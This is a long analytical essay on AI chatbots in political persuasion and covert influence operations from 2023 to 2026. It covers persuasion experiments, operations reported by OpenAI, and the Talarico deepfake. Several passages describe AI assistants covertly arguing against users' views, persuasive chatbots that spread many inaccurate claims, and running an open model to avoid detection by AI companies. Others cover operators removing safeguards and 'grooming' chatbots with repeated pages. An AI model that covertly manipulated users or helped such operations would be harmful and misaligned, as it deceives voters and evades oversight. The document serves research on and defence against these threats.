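The text generators of 2016 could do none of this reliably. Templates could not answer an unexpected objection, and Markov chains and small neural networks might switch sides partway through an argument. The IRA's staff could argue with a stranger for nine minutes, but each could hold only a few such conversations at a time.

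### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. The most persuasive was supplying facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released several months apart and probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

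The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without using an AI company's servers, where the company might notice it.

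The extra claims were often wrong. The fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when researchers prompted it to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

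The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. So an operator who only wants to persuade doesn't need to ask for disinformation, but may spread a lot of false information anyway.

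### Voters and candidates

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about most policies. Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 and summarised in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. It argued for Kamala Harris with some participants and for Donald Trump with others, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

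The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and* puts the American figure at nearly 4, after chats of about six minutes. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and also when the chatbot discussed policy rather than personality. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Opinions shifted by more than 10 points in Massachusetts, where the chats were about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

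Vargiu and Nai compare the effect on candidate support with that of political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but support and vote choice are different measures. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump. Such a change affects the votes only of people near the middle of the scale, and the average shift does not show how many people were there.

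According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Chen and colleagues also had some of their 2025 chatbots claim to be human, and these were no more persuasive than the ones that said they were AI. A covert operator may still need to pose as human to start a conversation, but there is little sign that doing so makes the arguments more persuasive.

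### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several recent models with skilled human persuaders. These included 19 professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters, and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000.

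Participants in the persuasion groups did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a subject unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
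| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader did better than the AI average by a statistically significant margin.

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

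A bot posing as a person would give itself away by instantly answering with 300 words of statistics, and participants rated the slowed-down models as more human. A disguised bot might therefore have to give up most of its advantage over a skilled debater, though unlike the debater it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the model by 21.

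The rules suited the models because the conversations took place in writing, while canvassers are used to talking, and nobody could paste in a prepared answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive face to face, or with someone who already knows them. But influence operations on social media also mostly reach strangers in writing.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

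All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the chatbot has to wait for an opportunity. They built an AI assistant and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they divided 3,160 users at random into three groups:

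- For eight weeks, the first group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- The second group used an unmodified assistant.
- The third group also used an unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Before the final conversation, eight weeks of hidden argument had shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with the other two groups. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. The single conversation that argued openly shifted support by 21 points, compared with the second group, which had chatted about autumn instead.

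The 21 points are a change in the share of people who supported the payment, so they are not comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiment. Velez and colleagues also used a five-point scale, on which the open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49. That is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to those 13 points.

After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen one of the hidden arguments, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every user's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw an argument about basic income, and the assistant mentioned the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations.

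Low exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden arguments moved people who received them about a fifth as much as the open conversation did. The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose assistant had an opportunity to raise the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was two-fifths of the open conversation's. But whether people fell into this subgroup depended on how they used the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

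Users in the first group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully might persuade more people but would probably lose more users.

The experiment simulates the position of a company that controls a popular assistant. An operator with fake accounts lacks that access to users and first has to get a stranger to reply.

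### From the laboratory to an election

Few people may want that conversation. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 joined, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid. They also cite Anthropic's figures showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion gives participants no choice about exposure and ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Voters who object to it can choose not to answer.

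On the other hand, people who start a conversation often continue. Participants in the Science experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so getting people to start a conversation may be harder than keeping them in it.

If a conversation is 1.41 times as persuasive as a written message, as with GPT-4o, an operator needs 100/1.41, or about 71, conversations to match the effect of 100 people reading the message. With GPT-4.5's ratio of 1.52, it needs about 66. If only ten people would talk for every 100 who would read, the operator would do better to send the message. This assumes that people read the message as carefully as survey participants do, which is unlikely for a post in a busy feed.

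Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but they judged the ordinary methods much easier to expand. Chatbots have become more persuasive since, which should lower their cost per voter if attention costs the same.

The effects also fade:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
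|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last of these experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the 21-point effect they measured lasted. If it faded at the rate in the second row, about 8 points would have remained after a month. An operator would therefore do best to hold the conversations shortly before the vote or to repeat them, but researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated open conversations accumulate.

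Participants in the main conversation experiments usually heard from one advocate on each issue. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. This may be one reason ordinary campaign contact has an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. If a Harris chatbot and a Trump chatbot both reach the same voter, their effects could largely cancel out. A chatbot would have a better chance of persuading voters on a local ballot measure that nobody else is campaigning about, because they have heard few arguments and may not hear a reply.

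## Influence operations that have used language models, 2023 to 2026

Real operators have mostly used language models to write posts, comments and articles, and seldom for the long conversations that worked best in experiments. One of the first networks that researchers identified was fox8, which Yang and Menczer named after one of the cryptocurrency websites it promoted. Their paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), described the network as 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to get their text from ChatGPT.

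The operator of the fox8 network exposed it by mistake. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often began with the words "as an AI language model", and the software behind the accounts tweeted some of these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase and used the accounts they found to identify the rest of the network. The accounts replied to and reposted one another so often that their connections stood out, but classifiers for machine-written text could not distinguish them from people. An operator who filtered out the refusals might have escaped the search, so fox8 is poor evidence of how common such networks were.

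*Digital Yard Signs* (2024), by researchers at Clemson University, describes a political network active in the 2024 campaign. At least 686 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) had posted more than 130,000 times since January, mostly in reply to other users. They supported Donald Trump and several Republican candidates for the Senate. The unknown operator started with OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Meta's open model Llama 3 without the usual safeguards. The accounts averaged about 190 posts each over most of a year, less than one a day, so the Oxford group's 2016 threshold of 50 election tweets a day would have missed them.

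*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one operation before and after it adopted a language model. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet and in 2023 began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators chose when to switch and may have changed other things at the same time, so the model may not explain all of the extra output. The finding on persuasiveness fits the experiment with GPT-3 propaganda, in which the model roughly matched human writers.

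### What OpenAI has reported

Much of the public evidence since then comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts it links to covert operations and publishes case studies. It often rates the operations' reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. In May 2024 it described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none scored above 2.

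Some later cases scored higher. The table draws on three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). The last row is a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October, and its rating comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

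| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | Comments and cartoons about American technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts; 10,000–20,000 subscribers for most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", probably from Russia | Translations and batches of comments | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
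| "Trolling Stone", from several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | A few hundred followers per Facebook page; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", probably from Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | At most about 3,000 followers per page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia | Internal reports | News coverage and a politician's response | 5 |

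The scale measures where a message travels, not how many people read it. An article on a small news site can score a 4 with few readers, while "Fish Food" scored a 3 with a tweet that had more than 150,000 views.

OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models. The person behind "No Bell" also used Google's Gemini for images, and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian marketing operation that tried to make its videos with other companies' tools. Nobody can monitor the use of a downloaded open model. The published cases therefore probably over-represent careless operators and those who use AI for only part of the work.

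OpenAI also has a stake in what it reports. One of the two Chinese campaigns in the June report blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and accounts linked to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public associated criticism of them with China. However, it acknowledged that the data-centre campaign drew on existing public concerns, and it found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

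### Writing and office work

The clearest change since 2016 is that operators no longer need to write well in their audience's language. The Internet Research Agency tested applicants' English and paid extra for it. The people behind "Fish Food" typically wrote their instructions in Russian and got posts in English and Spanish. Those promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

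When the operators worked without a language model, their text still contained obvious language errors. An article on the institute's website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" unchanged. The profile of "American Observer", one of the operation's Telegram channels, advertised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

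Copying is still common. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the institute attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was a report on migration by three researchers, which the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. The articles made the institute look respectable, and ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised them. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank, but Fortune (2026) found a listed author who had not known the website was using her name.

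Supervisors still check the work. The "No Bell" user pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian that they said came from their manager. Reviewers at the Internet Research Agency had corrected its writers in much the same way. Operations also still set quotas. Instructions for "Trolling Stone" required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the staff to send daily progress reports.

Influence operations have also used language models for some of their office work. In the "Dark Clark" operation, operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also generated some fake material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The reports gave investigators a description of the whole operation. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR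 that the Russians were looking for a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

Such reports are not reliable evidence of success, because the people writing them want to impress their managers. OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had taken credit for events they had not caused.

The use of language models for planning is harder to assess. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake emails from foreign residents and posts about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had not stopped the operation.

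### Running the accounts

Models have saved some labour in the second stage of an operation, but operators still have the basic problem of replacing the fake accounts that platforms keep removing. The Chinese user reported that, within days, platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi.

The group behind the data-centre posts, probably a private company working for provincial governments in China, asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. It also had ChatGPT edit a report on how to survive on Facebook, which advised building believable everyday personas, posting about lifestyle and current affairs, keeping backup accounts and avoiding visible links between accounts. The Internet Research Agency had done most of this in 2016, for example with its "Army of Jesus" page and its backup account for @TEN_GOP.

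One of the Facebook pages in "No Bell" was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", which suggests that the operators bought it ready-made, which can save time.

Influence operations that use automation still need staff. The Chinese user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere, along with thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm these figures, but it found real accounts and hashtags that matched parts of the reports.

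Some staff did work that a text generator could only support. According to the user, operators reported dissidents' accounts for invented violations and posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a critic. They also spread a fake obituary of a living activist, with pictures of a gravestone. According to the reports, some targets posted less or gave up as a result. Such harassment can succeed without persuading any member of the public.

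Criminals have automated conversation more than the political operators in these reports have. Romance scammers whom OpenAI traced to Cambodia bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and passed targets on to Telegram, where people and software shared the work. Human "mentors", using ChatGPT to write and translate, then pressed the victims for money. Judging by their messages, the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time.

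The staff behind "Matt Skiber" in 2016 had to conduct every conversation themselves. A political operator could now do as the scammers did, using software to make first contact and having people take over when a target looked promising. But the scammers still had to pay for advertisements to start the conversations, and they could recover that cost many times over from one victim, while a single changed vote is worth much less to a political operator.

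### Finding an audience

Easier text production has done little to help operators with the third stage, getting a message seen. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators without a credible way of putting content in front of people were "going to struggle getting it across".

The "Fish Food" case offers an unusually direct illustration. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts:

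| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Account's followers | More than 600,000 | 827 |
| Views | More than 150,000 | 57 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

The same model wrote the tweets from the same prompt, so the writing was probably of similar quality. The first account had about 700 times as many followers as the second, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The gap is so large that follower numbers are a much more likely explanation than the text, although six tweets with different wording are not a controlled experiment.

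Posting in large volumes did not make up for a lack of followers. The Chinese user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of these, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Takaichi did even worse. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and OpenAI found no meme on the art site Pixiv with more than 108 views.

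Several operations did better by publishing through news outlets that already had an audience. "No Bell" placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. An Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operation's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

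This is the best evidence in these cases that better text helped an operation reach people. An editor can reject a submission for clumsy English, whereas a reposting bot needs no editor's approval. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have struggled to get such articles published a few years earlier. But one of the seven personas posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

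The method is older than ChatGPT. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* notes that Russia used a false persona to place articles on several independent news sites in 2016 and hired unwitting freelance journalists in 2020. In 2024 Russia secretly paid popular American influencers. A language model would have helped most with the 2016 operation, because the freelancers could already write and the influencers already had followers.

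"Dark Clark", the operation with the highest rating, depended even less on generated text. It ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees did genuine research without knowing they worked for Russians. The operatives also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. A single email could persuade a school to hold such an event, and a competent human forger could have written it. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI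 age".

### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026, officials and researchers warned that Russia, China and Iran were using AI to plan and produce propaganda. On 15 October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been the most aggressive online, according to people familiar with American intelligence. But it was not yet clear whether the three countries were using their new AI methods against the midterms. Defences had meanwhile weakened. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies was declining.

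A week later, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported on fake celebrity videos that urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates.

Americans also used AI in their own campaigns. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cited the Wesleyan Media Project, which had identified 220 political advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 elections. Much of this content carried no notice that AI had been used, so it could mislead voters, but its sponsors, unlike covert operators, could buy an audience.

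The best-known covert attack was on James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video in which a supposed former pupil accused him of abuse during his time as a teacher. The video was probably AI-generated and the accusation was false. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

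*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a report in a partisan newsletter, describes how the video spread. Someone had opened the account in September under a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. If that is right, bots were among the first to share the story, as in 2016, and a person with a large following again supplied much of the audience.

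The Council on Foreign Relations put the audience at more than 850,000 people in the first day, before X suspended the account. If that figure counts views, the number of people was probably lower. Texas has about 9 per cent of the American population, so if the viewers were spread evenly across the country, roughly 77,000 lived there. Texans may well have made up a larger share because the story was about a Texan candidate, but some viewers will have been abroad.

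The video did far better than the campaign against Takaichi, although both appear to have used AI-made material. The video made a shocking accusation in a close race, and an account that already had an audience shared it. The bots of 2016 also could not produce realistic fake video, so text generators account for only part of the change since then.

### When chatbots repeat the claim

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Both repeated the accusation, as did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above some search results. The sources AI Overview cited did not mention the matter.

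A chatbot can learn a false claim from its training text, which takes months, or find it by searching the web when someone asks a question. The Talarico claim was less than a day old, so the chatbot much more likely found it through a search. At that point there were posts about the accusation but few reliable articles refuting it, a gap that researchers call a "data void". Search engines had the same weakness in the 2010s, when they returned Russian propaganda on subjects that few reliable sources had covered.

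Chatbots do much better with older or more settled information. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported tests by the Brennan Center for Justice in which chatbots consistently rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A chatbot can find many published rebuttals of a familiar rumour but none of a new deepfake in its first few hours.

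An operator could try to exploit this by publishing many pages that repeat a claim so that chatbots will find it. People call this "grooming" a chatbot, and it resembles the old link farms, whose pages were also meant for machines. A language model can produce such pages cheaply. The Council on Foreign Relations thought it unclear whether Storm-1516 had aimed at chatbots or simply benefited from them. American campaigners are also openly interested in influencing chatbots' answers. Xinhua describes a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them.

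The Council's article argued that chatbots could bring such content to a far larger audience than any social media meme. No published figures support this claim in Talarico's case. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI search summaries reach more people, with about two in five voters in a survey cited by Xinhua having received election details from one. But only those who searched for Talarico during the gap could have seen the false answer.

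Someone who asks a chatbot NewsGuard's question, whether Talarico has faced an accusation of abuse, has probably already heard the rumour. For that person the chatbot confirms the rumour rather than spreading it, which may be more damaging. For some hours, a careful voter who doubted an anonymous post and checked it with a chatbot could get the wrong answer.

### Effects on opinion and votes

The last stage, the effect on voters, remains almost as obscure as it was in 2016. American intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign country had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to people who described a classified assessment to Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. They did find that Russia, China and Iran had run influence campaigns. Because the assessment is secret, outsiders can't tell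 whether or how the agencies measured changes in voters' opinions.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how foreign operations affected the 2026 vote. Sixteen days after the vote, Bode and Groome summarised research on election officials' use of AI and the accuracy of chatbots. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta wrote about influence operations more generally. She said AI could increase the quantity and quality of their content, but its effect on public opinion was still in question.

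A survey panel like the one from 2016 could compare voters who saw the Talarico video with similar voters who did not. Measuring how much the chatbots contributed would also require knowing how many people received the false answer. Google and Microsoft are best placed to find out, but neither responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

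## Whether text quality was the limiting factor

Nobody has measured how AI-written propaganda affected the 2026 vote, so people who want to judge the danger often look back to 2016. The case for staying calm has five steps:

1. The operations of 2016 already had fluent text, because people wrote it or software copied it from people.
2. Those operations had little measurable effect on votes.
3. Fluency was therefore not their limiting factor.
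4. Newer models mainly add fluency and volume.
5. Newer models therefore add little to the danger.

### The sceptics' case

Several well-known sceptics defend most of this reasoning, though few people spell out every step. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that the internet already contains far more false content than anyone reads. Heavy consumers have no better access to it than other people but want it more, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find in every country but more popular in corrupt ones. Writing more of them by machine doesn't create more readers, and the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck".

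Simon, Altay and Mercier also cite an estimate that generative AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance, because reliable content is so much more common. That threshold applies to the whole information environment, but an operation in a close election can succeed far below it, since about 39,000 switched votes in the right places would have changed the result in 2016.

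In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One of the supposed deepfakes actually used a hired actor.

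The best-known case was a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1.

One recording costs only a few hundred dollars, but 10,000 different ones at $300 each would cost $3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore showed that AI was unnecessary for the operations that took place, but they did not rule out that it could make new ones affordable. They also priced photo editors, video editors and voice actors, so their estimates are a poor guide to the value of generated text.

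They add that false stories succeed mostly with people who already agree with them and don't mind crude editing, which explains why low-quality fakes do well. This fits the chatbot experiments less well, since the chatbots in the 2024 election study had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which is unrelated to the DCWeekly study of the same name, offers another reason for the modest use of AI. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. A covert foreign operator has less of a reputation to lose, so it may not show the same restraint.

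### Did the operations of 2016 have enough good text?

Election bot operators had plenty of fluent text. Most bots reposted what people had written, and the Internet Research Agency's staff wrote well enough to attract hundreds of thousands of followers. But large networks of accounts also need varied text, and some operators ran short of it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) reports that investigators often detected the botnets of 2014 to 2016 by their repeated wording. Twitter later changed how it calculated trending topics so that bots would count for less.

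A shortage of original writing also exposed a more ambitious operation. Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center and submitted articles to real publications under the names of invented journalists. The operators began to copy text from one persona's articles into another's. An editor who had received one of the articles asked about the copying, got an odd reply and started investigating. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers, some of whom became suspicious and exposed the outlets they were writing for. With a language model, the operators would not have needed to plagiarise or hire freelancers.

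The claim that the 2016 operations had little measurable effect is sound for Twitter but remains untested for Facebook and Instagram.

Even if both claims about 2016 were entirely true, they would show only that fluent text was not enough. An operation with fluent text may fail because few people read it, but much better text could still have won it more readers or changed more of their minds.

### A simple model

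The total effect of an operation on votes is roughly a product:

votes changed = messages × chance of being seen × effect per exposure

Here a post counts as one message for every feed it appears in. The numbers below are invented, except the 5 per cent chance that a message is seen, which Grinberg and colleagues assumed for Twitter feeds.

| Scenario | Messages | Chance of being seen | Exposures | Effect per exposure | Votes changed |
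|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| Ten times the messages, same attention | 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| Ten times the effect per exposure | 10 million | 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| Every factor 50% higher | 15 million | 7.5% | 1,125,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 169 |

In the second row, readers have no more time for the operation's messages than before, so each message is a tenth as likely to be seen and the extra volume achieves nothing. A larger effect per exposure increases the total in the same proportion. In the last row, a moderate improvement of 50 per cent at every stage more than triples the total, so looking for a single limiting factor can be misleading.

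People's total attention is limited, but a small operation uses so little of it that it has room to gain more. If one message in a thousand in a feed is the operator's, raising that to ten in a thousand could win nearly ten times the views by displacing other people's posts. The harder problem is getting posts into the feed. The Chinese unit that kept count of its posts had plenty of text, but hardly any of it drew a response.

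Conversation with a bot has a larger effect per person but reaches fewer people. Suppose that 500,000 people see a message and that it changes one vote in 10,000, or 50 votes. If one in a hundred of those people starts talking to the bot, and a conversation changes one vote in a hundred, the 5,000 conversations change another 50 votes. The effect per person is 100 times as large, but the operation's total only doubles.

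### What newer models add besides fluency

The claim that newer models mainly add fluency and volume is the weakest step in the argument. That claim fairly described GPT-2, but models in 2026 can hold a persuasive conversation with a stranger, which no program could do in 2016.

Goldstein and colleagues sort the possible effects of language models into changes in actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text may attract actors who could not have afforded a staff of writers. One researcher trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 new ones there. Operators may also change their behaviour, for instance by using chatbots to talk to targets one at a time. Models may help operators who don't know the audience's culture produce more convincing content, and that content may be harder to trace because each post can be worded differently.

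The results of one large operation in 2016 don't limit what many smaller ones could achieve together, although the smaller ones would compete for some of the same readers. But Goldstein and colleagues present these changes as possibilities, and a better model directly supplies only the first of the four things they say a propagandist needs, which are a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and a susceptible audience.

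*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary their wording and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they think this shows the limits of an operation run by people, who cost money, post slowly and take a long time to learn what works. They argue that a swarm of AI agents could map a social network, join the communities most open to its message and stay there for years.

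If they are right, the factors in the model are not independent. A thousand posts from apparently unconnected neighbours could suggest that most people agree, even though the same number from one apparent source may persuade nobody. More messages would then increase the effect of each exposure. This is the most serious challenge to the argument from 2016, because volume would be useful even when attention is scarce. But the bots of 2016 also simulated popularity, if crudely, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" and do not report a swarm that has changed an election.

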